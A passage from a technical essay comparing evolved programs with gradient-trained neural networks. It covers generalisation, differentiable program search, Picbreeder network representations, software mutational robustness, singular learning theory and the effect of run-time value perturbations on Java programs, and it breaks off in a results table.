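One explanation is that programs use fewer inputs, which leaves fewer accidental patterns to learn. The best evidence comes from four KAREL tasks. On their large grids, the network that received the whole grid scored 0.01 or less, while the simpler network with only local information scored 1.00. Fewer inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the network with a learned memory had the same local information and still did badly. The advantage also isn't specific to code, since a person can give a network fewer inputs too. But evolution can drop inputs by itself. For example, one evolved routing rule in the 2024 scheduling study used only three features.

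Programs may also generalise better because the search optimises them less thoroughly. A car that never learned to take the training track at full speed is less likely to crash on a sharper bend. If this is right, programs should lose their advantage when a search optimises them harder. FSW fits that prediction well, with very good results on its own type of problem and terrible ones elsewhere. The evolved scheduling rules don't fit it, because they scored best on both familiar and larger factories. Hard optimisation may do damage mainly when the training cases lack something that matters later, such as sharp bends or a choice between 50 machines.

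Access to data structures is a separate advantage. With a queue, a program of fixed length can search a maze of any size, and a short proof shows that breadth-first search always finds a shortest path if one exists. Testing a network on any number of mazes could not prove the same about it. The experimental evidence is thin because it consists of one evolved program that had the full map and small networks that apparently did not. A fairer test would give the networks the map, or restrict the program to the local sensors and make it build its own map as it moves.

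Hand-written code can also use queues. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm that was almost certainly in the language model's training data, and a programmer with the map could write it in a few minutes.

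## Differentiability: what a gradient changes in the search and in the result

The gradient used to train a network lists the slope of the error with respect to each weight, which gives a direction for adjusting all the weights at once. Estimating it for the 257-weight scheduling network by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 257 extra runs per step. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the calculation and finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs, whether the network has 257 weights or a billion.

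An evolutionary search gets much less information from each run than gradient-based training does, because a variant's score doesn't show which part of the code to change or in which direction.

### A threshold without a slope

Suppose a program outputs 1 if x > t and 0 otherwise, and the data are x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The program makes one error if 1 ≤ t < 2, because it outputs 1 for x = 2, and no errors if 2 ≤ t < 3. If the search starts at t = 1.5, moving t to 1.4 or 1.6 still leaves one error. The slope is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change t, although increasing it to 2 would remove the error.

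A smooth threshold restores the slope. It replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

where k sets how steep the rise is. The error is the sum of (p(x) − y)² over the four cases, where y is the correct label. With k = 1 and t = 1.5, the outputs are 0.38, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.92, and the slope of the error is −0.40, so raising t reduces the error. A step of twice that size takes t to 2.31, where the original program makes no errors. Further steps bring t to 2.5, halfway between the two groups.

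The smooth version is less exact. Even at t = 2.5, it outputs 0.38 for x = 2 and 0.62 for x = 3, where the right answers are 0 and 1. Raising k to 10 improves these outputs to 0.01 and 0.99, but it also flattens the error at other values of t. At t = 1.5, the slope shrinks to −0.13 with k = 10 and to about a billionth with k = 50. The usual compromise is to search with the smooth version and restore the hard threshold at the end. That works here, but in a program with many thresholds the hard version can behave differently from the smooth one, so it needs to be tested again.

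A search for a single threshold doesn't need a gradient, because a random t between 0 and 5 is perfect one time in five. With ten such thresholds, and a score that gives no credit until all ten are right, random guessing would take about 10 million attempts on average.

### Searching for code by gradient

Researchers have applied the same smoothing to whole programs. A differentiable interpreter runs a program whose instructions are not yet chosen, and gives each possible instruction a weight. Suppose one instruction is "add" with weight p and "subtract" with weight 1 − p, and an example requires the inputs 3 and 1 to give 4. The interpreter keeps both results, 4 with weight p and 2 with weight 1 − p. The loss is −log p, which falls as p rises, so gradient descent raises p towards 1. Once every choice has all its weight on one option, the program is ordinary source code.

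Tracking every combination of choices would soon take too much computation. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) therefore keeps separate weights for each variable and treats the variables as independent, which loses information. For example, a value that is 0 or 1 with equal weight always matches its own copy, but an interpreter that treats the two as independent calculates that they match only half the time.

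Gradient descent can fail on a puzzle that is easy to solve by hand. Binary values are arranged in a ring, the first is 0, and each value must equal its neighbours. A person can solve this by going round the ring and writing 0 everywhere. Gradient descent often stops with a stretch of 1s still in the ring. At each end of the stretch is a value of 0.5, with a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, and the slopes from these two neighbours cancel. Gaunt and colleagues proved that the number of these dead ends grows exponentially with the size of the ring. Plain gradient descent solved the puzzle in all runs with 4 values, 53% with 8, 14% with 16 and none with 32. Adding random noise to the gradient and tuning the settings helped up to 64 values, but no setting they tried worked with 128.

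They then compared gradient descent with three solvers that work directly on discrete choices: an integer programming solver, the logic solver Z3, and Sketch, which fills the gaps in a partly written program. All four received the same examples and the same 12 problems, three for each way of representing a program. The table counts the problems that each method solved at least once.

| Form of the program | Gradient descent, tuned | Integer programming | Z3 | Sketch |
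|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logic circuit | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks with jumps | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Assembly code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The totals overstate how well gradient descent did against the solvers, because it had up to 2,400 runs per problem while each solver had one. On one of its six problems, only 5% of runs succeeded even with the best settings. On two of the circuits, all 2,400 runs failed, though a single run took 35 to 80 times as long as Z3 took to find the answer. When each run was five times as long, one succeeded on the first circuit and three on the second.

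Gradient descent built a simple logic gate in 36% of runs when given two components and in 60% when given three. The spare component adds variables to adjust, which seems to give the search more ways out of a dead end. The solvers generally slowed down as problems grew, so gradient descent may suit cases where the required program size is unknown.

Gaunt and colleagues' 2016 comparison covers tiny programs and includes no evolutionary method. It is good evidence that making code differentiable does not make it easy to find. However, they measured the time taken to fit the examples and did not test the programs on new ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether a program found by gradient would generalise differently from the same program found another way.

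### Networks found without gradients

Work on networks found without gradients suggests that good generalisation does not depend on them. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights repeatedly until they found a network that fitted the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes this method, called guess-and-check, and reports that Chiang and colleagues obtained generalisation comparable to that of gradient descent.

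Guess-and-check is practical only for very small training sets. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of matching each yes-or-no label, fitting 16 labels would take about 65,000 guesses and fitting 100 would take about 10^30. The experiment therefore can't be repeated on anything like a modern image classifier.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of guess-and-check to the way weights determine a network's function, because random weights in ordinary networks mostly produce simple functions. The paper reproduced the result with a different measure of error, but not with an architecture designed to lack this preference for simple functions. Guess-and-check therefore depends on the kind of network, and would not work with just any flexible formula.

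Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data. Let the network have D layers of W units, and suppose a smaller network, with d layers of w units, could also explain the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the probability of a wrong answer on a new case is then at most about

w·d·W·D / n

where n is the number of training examples. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways, so a random choice among the networks that fit is likely to behave like it.

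The theorem also covers training data with some wrong labels, but the guarantee weakens quickly as their share ε grows. The bound is at least about W·ε, so with 1,000 units per layer it guarantees nothing once more than one label in a thousand is wrong.

In other cases, gradient descent does better. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess-and-check can generalise worse than gradient descent in matrix factorisation, where the model fills in a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. In its experiments, guess-and-check improved as the networks became deeper and got worse as they became wider, while gradient descent did well throughout.

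Evolution strategies replace blind guessing with small random changes to one set of weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂_n ε_n

where θ is the list of weights, α the step size, N the number of variants, ε_n the random change in variant n and r̂_n its score, rescaled so that the average is zero. Changes that led to good scores count positively and changes that led to bad scores count negatively.

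This method can move the hard threshold that gradient descent could not. Starting at t = 1.5, it tries changes of +1 and −1. The program makes no errors at t = 2.5 and two at t = 0.5, so the rescaled scores are 1 and −1. The average of score times change is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1, and with a step size of 0.75, t moves to 2.25, where the program makes no errors. The smoothing comes from averaging over changes large enough to cross the jump, while the program itself remains non-smooth.

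In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight of language models with billions of weights, which many researchers had thought impractical. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes their results as competitive with reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematical reasoning. The method needs only scores, so it also suits goals that backpropagation handles badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used it to train models on the relation between two separate outputs, the model's answer to a question and its answer about whether it knows the answer.

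These results tell us less about generalisation than guess-and-check does, because fine-tuning starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained. Evolution strategies also roughly follow the gradient, which they estimate from random samples. Training from scratch is a harder test, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it needs large populations of variants.

Gradient descent is therefore not always necessary for generalisation, and the network's structure explains part of what people have credited to gradient descent. The size of that part is unknown for large networks, because nobody can run guess-and-check on them. The gradient's clearest practical benefit is that it makes networks with millions of weights feasible to train.

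### One picture from two networks

A gradient might affect how a network organises its calculations even if it doesn't affect the answers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture, one evolved and one trained.

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose the most appealing, and received a new set of variations on them. Other visitors could continue breeding from any published picture. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. An algorithm called NEAT altered the weights and gradually added new units and connections. Each unit in a network produces one number per pixel, so researchers can display its output as a picture.

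Kumar and colleagues took three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Gradient descent got stuck on the skull network's irregular wiring, so they converted each network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then gave each converted network random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the finished picture. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals.

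The two networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, none of the 12 layers before the output is left-right symmetric. Its units show irregular patches that combine into a symmetric skull only at the end.

The evolved and trained networks also responded differently when Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, changing a single weight swung the stem. Changes to the trained skull network distorted the image in meaningless ways, and in the trained apple network, changing the apple's size also altered its stem.

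Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, because the network encodes each regularity once and keeps distinct features separate. They call the second kind fractured and entangled, and compare it to spaghetti code full of copied passages and special cases. They argue that this second kind could limit generalisation, creativity and further learning in large models too.

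Two checks make it less likely that the difference comes from the method used to examine the networks. Trained networks built from the most common type of unit were just as disorganised. Changing many weights at once in random directions, instead of one at a time, still produced meaningful variations in the evolved networks and distortions in the trained ones.

But Kumar and colleagues used only three pictures and judged the networks' organisation by eye. All three pictures also came from evolved networks, so each was certain to suit at least one tidy network. A fairer set would include pictures from other sources.

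The selection process is a more serious confound. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among variations of a network's picture, which favored networks whose weight changes produced interesting variations. This is close to the property that Kumar and colleagues later tested. Gradient descent only reduced the pixel differences between a network's picture and its target. Picbreeder's networks also started small and had no fixed target. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry emerged long before anything resembled a skull.

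Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these differences and cite an experiment that separates some of them. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks to reproduce fixed Picbreeder pictures, without human selection. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that they were less tidy. If so, the lack of a fixed target did more to make the originals tidy than the lack of a gradient did.

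The argument about large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They see this as a sign that the model uses separate internal procedures for the same sum. Other faults could produce the same mistake. GPT-4 answers correctly, but that could be because its internal organisation is better or because it has seen more examples.

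### Changing the selector, the wiring and the loss

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with a model that can interpret images making the selections instead of people. Changing weights in one of the resulting skull networks gave fairly smooth variations that mostly still looked like skulls, but no weight controlled just one feature, such as the mouth. This is only one network, but it suggests that some of the tidiness doesn't depend on people making the selections.

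In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) still trained networks by gradient descent but changed how they were wired. When they preserved an evolved network's pattern of connections and retrained its other weights, some symmetric internal features appeared. They also trained a fully connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343. This produced clearer features, but only when the network had the right number of layers for the picture.

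The tidiness test changes each weight slightly and uses an image model to check whether the picture still shows, for example, a skull. Networks pruned by three standard methods to the same number of weights scored zero, while those pruned by the paper's own method scored above zero. The test is imperfect because a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead:

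total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction loss

A second network compresses the activity of the first network's units and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is added to the first network's training loss with weight λ. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so this term favors them. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had units with visibly more regular patterns.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Networks often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they solve unseen ones. With the extra term, the typical network reached 99% accuracy on unseen examples in about a twelfth as many steps as with a standard penalty on large weights alone. Each step also runs and updates the second network, so the saving in computation is smaller.

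A network's organisation can affect how much it forgets when it learns something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained networks on only part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth. They gradually changed the target from a closed mouth to an open one and back, 30 times, then measured the damage to the rest of the picture. On four such tasks, the evolved networks preserved the rest of the picture better than the trained ones. When the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, all the networks did badly.

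Most of these targets came from varying a weight in the evolved networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore made two more with an image-editing model. The evolved network again did better in the end, but measured by pixel error, it took between 26 and 67 rounds to pull ahead. Its smaller size doesn't explain why it did better, since networks trained from scratch with the same wiring did worse than larger ones.

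A simpler test removed evolution altogether. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and retrained it on positive x only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back. Because the two halves join early in the network, a later weight can change the slope on both sides together. The hand-built network preserved the negative side better than a trained one, as long as the slope changed in small steps. An extra loss that encouraged symmetry also helped trained networks. On a butterfly task it reduced the damage by 47%, while encouraging the wrong symmetry increased it.

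Lehman and Stanley both worked on the original study and on Sheppard's, so independent support is still limited. But the experiments consistently show that gradient descent can produce tidier networks when the wiring or loss favours them. The evolved networks are differentiable too, and Lehman and Stanley retrained them by gradient descent, so differentiability can't be what makes a finished network hard to inspect. What the search rewards and the path it takes seem to matter more.

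None of these experiments included code. Most evolved programs come from searches that optimize a fixed score, so they are more like Woolley and Stanley's networks than Picbreeder's. Picbreeder's tidy results are a poor reason to expect tidy code from an ordinary evolutionary search.

### Evolved structure with numbers found by gradient

An engineer can use evolution to find a program's structure and a numerical method to tune its constants. The numerical method doesn't have to use gradients, and Pelleriti and colleagues tuned constants without them. A gradient helps little when there are only a few constants, but it becomes valuable when there are thousands.

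AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication is an example with thousands. A method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices corresponds to a way of writing a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 table of numbers, T, as a sum of simpler tables. Each simple table is the product of three lists of 16 numbers, u, v and w, and costs one multiplication. The search therefore has to choose a number of terms, R, and make

‖T − Σ u_r ⊗ v_r ⊗ w_r‖²

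equal to zero, where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next. With R = 48, there are 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 complex numbers to find. The error changes smoothly with all of them, so a gradient gives a direction for the whole set.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the program that AlphaEvolve evolved to find these numbers began as a standard gradient-descent method. An edit could, for example, replace that method with one that also estimates how the gradient changes. Across 54 matrix sizes, the evolved programs matched the best known number of multiplications in 38 cases and improved on it in 14.

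As in the threshold example, the search ends by returning to exact values. Novikov and colleagues round the numbers to the nearest whole or half number and check whether the sum equals T exactly, because with even a very small error, the method would multiply matrices only approximately. If the sum equals T, the method is correct for all matrices of that size and doesn't need testing on held-out cases.

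## Redundancy: how much random damage code and networks absorb

The LessWrong sceptic doubted that code could evolve, arguing that it lacks the redundancy of DNA. This claim concerns permanent changes to a program's text, not errors that arise while it runs. An experimenter can test it by randomly changing the text of working programs and counting how many still work.

### Deleting, copying and swapping statements

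Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, did this with 22 human-written programs, ranging from a 29-line sorting routine to a 59,000-line audio encoder. Together, the programs have over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests.

Each trial started with a program that passed all its tests. Schulte and colleagues deleted a random statement, copied one to another place or swapped two, then compiled the result and reran the tests. They mutated only statements that the tests run, since damage to any other statement would always look harmless. For a program P, a set of tests T and a set of mutations M, the mutational robustness is

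MutRB(P, T, M) = (mutants that compile and pass T) / (all mutants)

The average was 36.8%, and no program scored below 21.2%. The figure was similar for C source code and for assembly code, the processor instructions a compiler produces from it. Schulte and colleagues compare this with a yeast study in which almost 40% of gene deletions were harmless, though they warn against reading much into the similarity.

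Measured robustness depends on which mutations are tested. In Google's four-term scheduling formula, swapping any two terms is harmless, but deleting any one changes some of the scheduler's choices. Measured robustness would therefore be 100% if the experimenter only swapped terms and could be 0% if they only deleted them.

### Whether weak tests inflate the figure

A damaged program can also pass its tests because they miss the damage. To check for this, Schulte and colleagues compared programs whose tests differed in quality.

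| Programs | Share of statements that the tests run | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting routines | 100% | 26.7% |
| Four programs from a standard collection for research on testing | 82–96% | 29.8% |
| 14 everyday programs, such as web servers and compression tools | 38% on average | 43.7% |

They rightly conclude that weak tests don't fully explain the robustness, since over a quarter of mutations passed even the thorough tests. But weak tests probably explain some of it, so 27–30% is a safer estimate for well-tested code than 36.8%. In an extreme case, 84.8% of mutants passed a test of bubble sort that checked only that the program compiled and didn't crash.

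Schulte and colleagues also read 35 neutral variants of bubble sort and judged them all correct. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the output, and six did unnecessary work. The twelve with different spacing count as correct only because the task did not specify the spacing. If it had, the source code's robustness would have been about 18% instead of 27%. By the strictest standard, a mutant must behave exactly like the original on every input. In four earlier papers that used other kinds of mutation, 6–10% of mutants met this standard.

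*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (Harrand, Allier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on six Java libraries, adding, deleting or replacing statements. Of the 98,225 variants that compiled, 23.9% passed all the tests. The paper compares this with the 33.9% that Schulte and colleagues found for C source code, but that figure counts mutants that don't compile as failures. By that count, 13% of the 180,207 Java variants passed. Java's stricter type rules may account for part of the difference.

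The number of tests that ran a statement had almost no bearing on whether a mutation there was neutral. At statements run by only one test, 26.9% of variants passed, close to the overall rate. This weakens the objection about poor tests but doesn't remove it, because a test can run a statement without checking its effect. Harrand and colleagues read dozens of neutral variants and found that some were bugs, mostly at statements run by only one test.

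### What makes a mutation harmless

Mutations in these studies can be harmless for several reasons, the simplest of which is unused code. If a mutation inserts a statement that sets a variable, and the next statement overwrites that value, the insertion has no effect. This helps explain why 52% of additions to the Java libraries were neutral, compared with 22% of deletions.

Some operations also give the same result in any order. Quicksort divides a list in two and can sort the two parts in either order. Harrand and colleagues reversed the direction of loops in the Java libraries, and 73% of the resulting variants passed the tests.

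Other mutations change the behaviour to something equally acceptable. A hash function turns an object into a number that a program uses to look the object up. In one library, deleting a step of this calculation changed the numbers, but the new ones worked just as well for the tests. It can be hard to say what counts as acceptable. One neutral variant removed the body of a method that converts data types into a form suitable for storage, and it still passed all 624 tests that ran the method. Harrand and colleagues call this feature optional, but anyone who uses it would consider its removal a bug.

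True backup means that a second piece of code does the same job if the first fails. In a Java text library, for example, the method that centres text checks whether the padding is empty and, if so, replaces it with a space. It then calls two other methods that make the same check. Deleting the first check is harmless because the other two remain, but deleting all three would cause errors.

A program can lose code it needs and still work only if it has backup code that does the same job. Counting harmless single deletions can't measure this backup, because deleting useless code is harmless too. An experimenter would have to look for statements that can be deleted individually without harm but not together, and neither study did this systematically.

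### Several mutations at once

If mutations act independently and each has a 36.8% chance of being neutral, a program survives ten at once with probability 0.368^10, or about 0.005%. Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023), in *Evolving Software*, cite an earlier experiment that fits this pattern, in which 16% of single mutations and 0.06% of sets of four were neutral. Independence predicts 0.16^4, or 0.07%, for sets of four.

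Testing after every mutation lets a search accumulate more neutral mutations. A search that discards each harmful mutation before trying another needs about 27 attempts to accumulate ten neutral ones, while a search that makes all ten mutations at once needs about 22,000. Schulte and colleagues tested after every mutation on an insertion sort with 175 lines of assembly code and produced 100 working variants, each 250 neutral mutations away from the original.

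The variants became more robust, although nobody selected for robustness. A variant that tolerates many mutations is more likely to leave working descendants, so such variants gradually take over. The variants also grew longer, which suggests that useless instructions provided part of the robustness. When Schulte and colleagues rejected any variant longer than the original, robustness still rose slightly.

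Another approach is to test mutations one at a time and then combine the harmless ones. Renzullo and colleagues tried all 41,344 possible single mutations of `units`, a program of about 1,000 lines that converts measurements, and found that 35.6% were neutral. When they applied 190 randomly chosen neutral mutations together, half of the resulting programs still passed the tests. Nearly all of these mutations must have been insertions or swaps, because a program with 100 statements has only 100 possible deletions but about 10,000 ways to copy one statement after another. The result therefore doesn't mean that the program could lose 190 statements.

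### How harmless mutations help a search

A mutation that is harmless on the existing tests can still fix a bug that those tests miss. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, without using any information about the bugs. Of the 55,000 variants, 207 passed a held-out test for a bug, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, across eight of the programs. Most of the repairs were more than five lines away from the bug. Because each bug had only one held-out test, some of the repairs may have passed it and still been wrong.

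Combining neutral mutations lets a single test run check many possible repairs. Renzullo and colleagues model the chance of finding a repair among n combined mutations as roughly

P(n) = a · n · e^(−bn)

where a is the chance that one mutation repairs the bug and b measures how quickly added mutations break the program. For `units`, half of the programs survive 190 mutations, so b is about 0.0036. The formula then has its peak at n = 1/b, or about 274. The measured peak was at 271 mutations, where 2.2% of the programs were repaired, compared with 0.022% for single mutations. Repairs were on average 42 times as frequent at the peak for seven bugs in C programs, and seven times as frequent for ten bugs in Java programs. For four of the Java bugs, though, combining mutations gave no improvement.

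Harmless changes can also help a search reach repairs that need more than one edit. *Neutrality and epistasis in program space* reports that 9% of the repairs found for `look`, a small dictionary tool, came from mutations that worked only in combination. In *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution*, Renzullo, Forrest and Moses (2017) mapped 201 working versions of the same tool and found its repairs in separate clusters. Searchers that had drifted to different versions could therefore find different repairs.

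### Redundancy in trained networks

Some of a network's redundancy resembles redundancy in code. A dead neuron is like unused code, and reordering intermediate units is like reordering independent statements. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes another symmetry for units that output max(0, input). If such a unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, changing them to 6 and 1 leaves the network's output the same.

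These symmetries create many encodings of the same behaviour but offer little protection against damage. Random damage is very unlikely to double one weight and also halve the one that compensates for it. Similarly, many versions of a program may be correct, but a random edit seldom turns one correct version into another.

Wide networks have another kind of redundancy, because they contain the solutions of narrower ones. An engineer can widen a network without changing its output by copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies. For example, a weight of 2 can become 0.5 and 1.5, or any other pair that sums to 2. Each copy is only a partial backup, since deleting the one with weight 0.5 removes a quarter of the original contribution.

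Many networks also contain weights that engineers can prune, or delete, with little loss of performance, as Do, Shah and colleagues did with their picture-drawing network. But pruning doesn't measure tolerance of random damage, because the engineer chooses what to remove and often retrains the remaining weights, which can correct errors the removal caused.

Networks trained from different random starting weights offer the closest parallel to the 250-step path through insertion sort. Researchers have found paths between such networks along which the error stays low. After they reorder one network's units to match the other's, the error often stays low even along the straight line between the two.

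A percentage for networks would depend heavily on the size of the noise. In the earlier threshold example, the program labels all four cases correctly if t is between 2 and 3. If t starts at 2.5, adding random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 is always harmless. Noise between −1 and 1 is harmless half the time, and noise between −5 and 5 is harmless a tenth of the time. The 36.8% for code therefore doesn't show whether programs are more or less robust than networks.

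### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory connects redundancy with generalisation. It applies when many weight settings give the same behaviour, and it measures how freely the weights can vary near a good solution. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings that stay within ε of the lowest error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

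Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its error is u² + v². The settings with an error of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If v has no effect, the error is u², so u must lie between −√ε and √ε, while v can take any value. The area is then proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In general, λ equals half the number of weights in a model without redundancy and is smaller in a redundant one.

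*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the average error on new data, for n training examples, as

E[G_n] = λ/n + smaller terms

so with 1,000 examples, the expected error is about 0.001 for λ = 1 and 0.0005 for λ = 1/2. The number of weights doesn't appear separately in the formula, which helps explain how a network with far more weights than examples can still generalise.

The formula holds exactly for Bayesian learning, which averages over all weight settings according to how well each explains the data. It also favours redundant solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that when two solutions fit the training data equally well, the preference between them depends mainly on the difference in λ multiplied by log n. With 1,000 examples, a solution whose λ is smaller by 1/2 is favoured by about 32 to 1 (√1000).

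Gradient descent keeps only one weight setting, so the result doesn't automatically carry over. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why gradient descent with added noise might drift towards more redundant solutions, but its theory excludes networks built from max(0, x) units. Researchers can estimate λ around the solution that training reached and have observed that it is related to generalisation, but *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that no theory yet guarantees this relation.

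The theory can also describe programs. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, place the discrete codes of Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers, in a smooth space of "noisy" codes. Two codes that compute the same function can differ in how much they can be varied with little effect on their behavior, and Bayesian learning can then give one a higher probability than the other. Ordinary evolutionary search doesn't necessarily have the same bias, because it doesn't average over programs as Bayesian learning does.

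### Why simple behaviours have more encodings

Redundancy can affect generalisation in another way if some behaviours have far more encodings than others. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper limit on the probability P(x) that a random encoding produces the output x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K(x) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, but simple ones can be rare too, because this is only an upper limit.

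*Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) examined this bias in six-instruction programs that turn three true-or-false inputs into one output. With 200 possible instructions, there are 200^6 (6.4 × 10^13) possible programs but only 256 possible behaviours.

A program can copy the first input to the output with a single instruction, and two of the 200 possible instructions do this. If either comes last, the program's other five instructions can be anything, so at least 1% of all programs have this behaviour. A behaviour that depends on several instructions leaves fewer free to vary. In a random sample of a billion programs, Hu and colleagues found about 46 million with one behaviour that needs a single instruction, but only 3,130 and 772 with two behaviours that each need four.

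In the same system, 73.8% of single changes to random programs were neutral. Schulte and colleagues found about half that rate on average, but they tested useful programs, whereas many random ones do almost nothing. Behaviours with more encodings tend to be more robust. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reports that, across many biological and computational systems, a behaviour's robustness grows with the logarithm of its frequency.

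Random weights in ordinary networks also tend to produce simple functions, which helped explain why guess-and-check worked. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the strength of this bias by altering the network. Using the bias and how well each function fits the data, they could accurately predict which functions gradient descent finds. They conclude that networks generalise well because they are biased towards simple functions and the data has simple structure.

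A preference for simple solutions can mislead when the training data contains an easy shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features, which may stop working when the data changes. The preference therefore gives less reason to trust a solution on out-of-distribution cases.

### Evolved and hand-written code

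The two large robustness studies tested hand-written programs, and none of the studies here applied the same mutations to evolved and hand-written programs for the same task. The best indirect evidence is that Helmuth and colleagues shortened evolved PushGP programs by half or more on most exercises without changing any training result, whereas only 22% of single deletions in the Java libraries were neutral. These figures are not directly comparable, because repeated deletion can remove more code than the single-deletion rate suggests, but they are consistent with classical evolution leaving a lot of unused code.

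The insertion sort experiment suggests that repeated mutation and testing favours programs with useless instructions because these make mutations less likely to hit something important, even though the bloat makes the code harder to read. Selecting for shorter programs can counteract this. Deleting any term from Google's evolved scheduling formula changes some of its choices, so evolved code is not always more redundant than hand-written code.

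### Search and generalisation

Programs do have the redundancy evolution needs, contrary to the sceptic's claim. Code and networks both have many encodings for the same behaviour, long paths between working versions and, at least in the systems researchers have measured, a bias towards simple behaviour. Having redundancy therefore doesn't distinguish code from networks, though one may have much more of it than the other.

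There is good evidence that redundancy helps search in program repair, where harmless mutations led to fixes that the original tests did not require. Whether it also helps generalisation depends on where the redundancy is. If simple behaviours have more encodings, a search that samples encodings at random is more likely to find a simple behaviour, which helps when the true rule is simple. Unused code in the finished program gives no such benefit, and the PushGP programs passed the unseen cases more often after they were shortened.

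High mutational robustness is a poor reason to trust an evolved program on new inputs. A program can score highly on robustness because its behaviour is simple, because its tests are weak or because most of its code does nothing. Shortening the program and testing both versions on held-out cases is more informative.

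## Rigid semantics: whether errors in code are total and errors in networks gradual

Errors can also arise while an intact program runs, for example when a sensor reading is slightly off or radiation changes a bit in memory. If exact instructions make code brittle, such a small error should make a program crash or give a wrong answer, but should make a neural network's answer only slightly worse. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra taught that changing a single bit of software "can have the most drastic consequences", as Danglot, Preux and colleagues recall in *Correctness Attraction* (2016).

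### Changing one value during a run

Danglot and colleagues tested Dijkstra's view on ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines. In each run they added 1 to one integer at one moment. They covered every evaluation of every integer expression, which took about 2.5 million runs, and checked each output completely. The sorting program, for example, had to return all the original numbers in the right order. In a second experiment they reversed one true-or-false value, which often makes a program take a different branch or leave a loop too early.

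| Program | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after reversing a true-or-false value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection in images | 94% | 72% |
| Roots of polynomials | 90% | 84% |
| Longest common sequence | 89% | 55% |
| Sorting (quicksort) | 77% | 47% |
| Compression | 76% | 0.8% |
| Sudoku | 68% | 53% |
| RSA encryption | 54% | 50% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| RC4 encryption | 38% | 8% |
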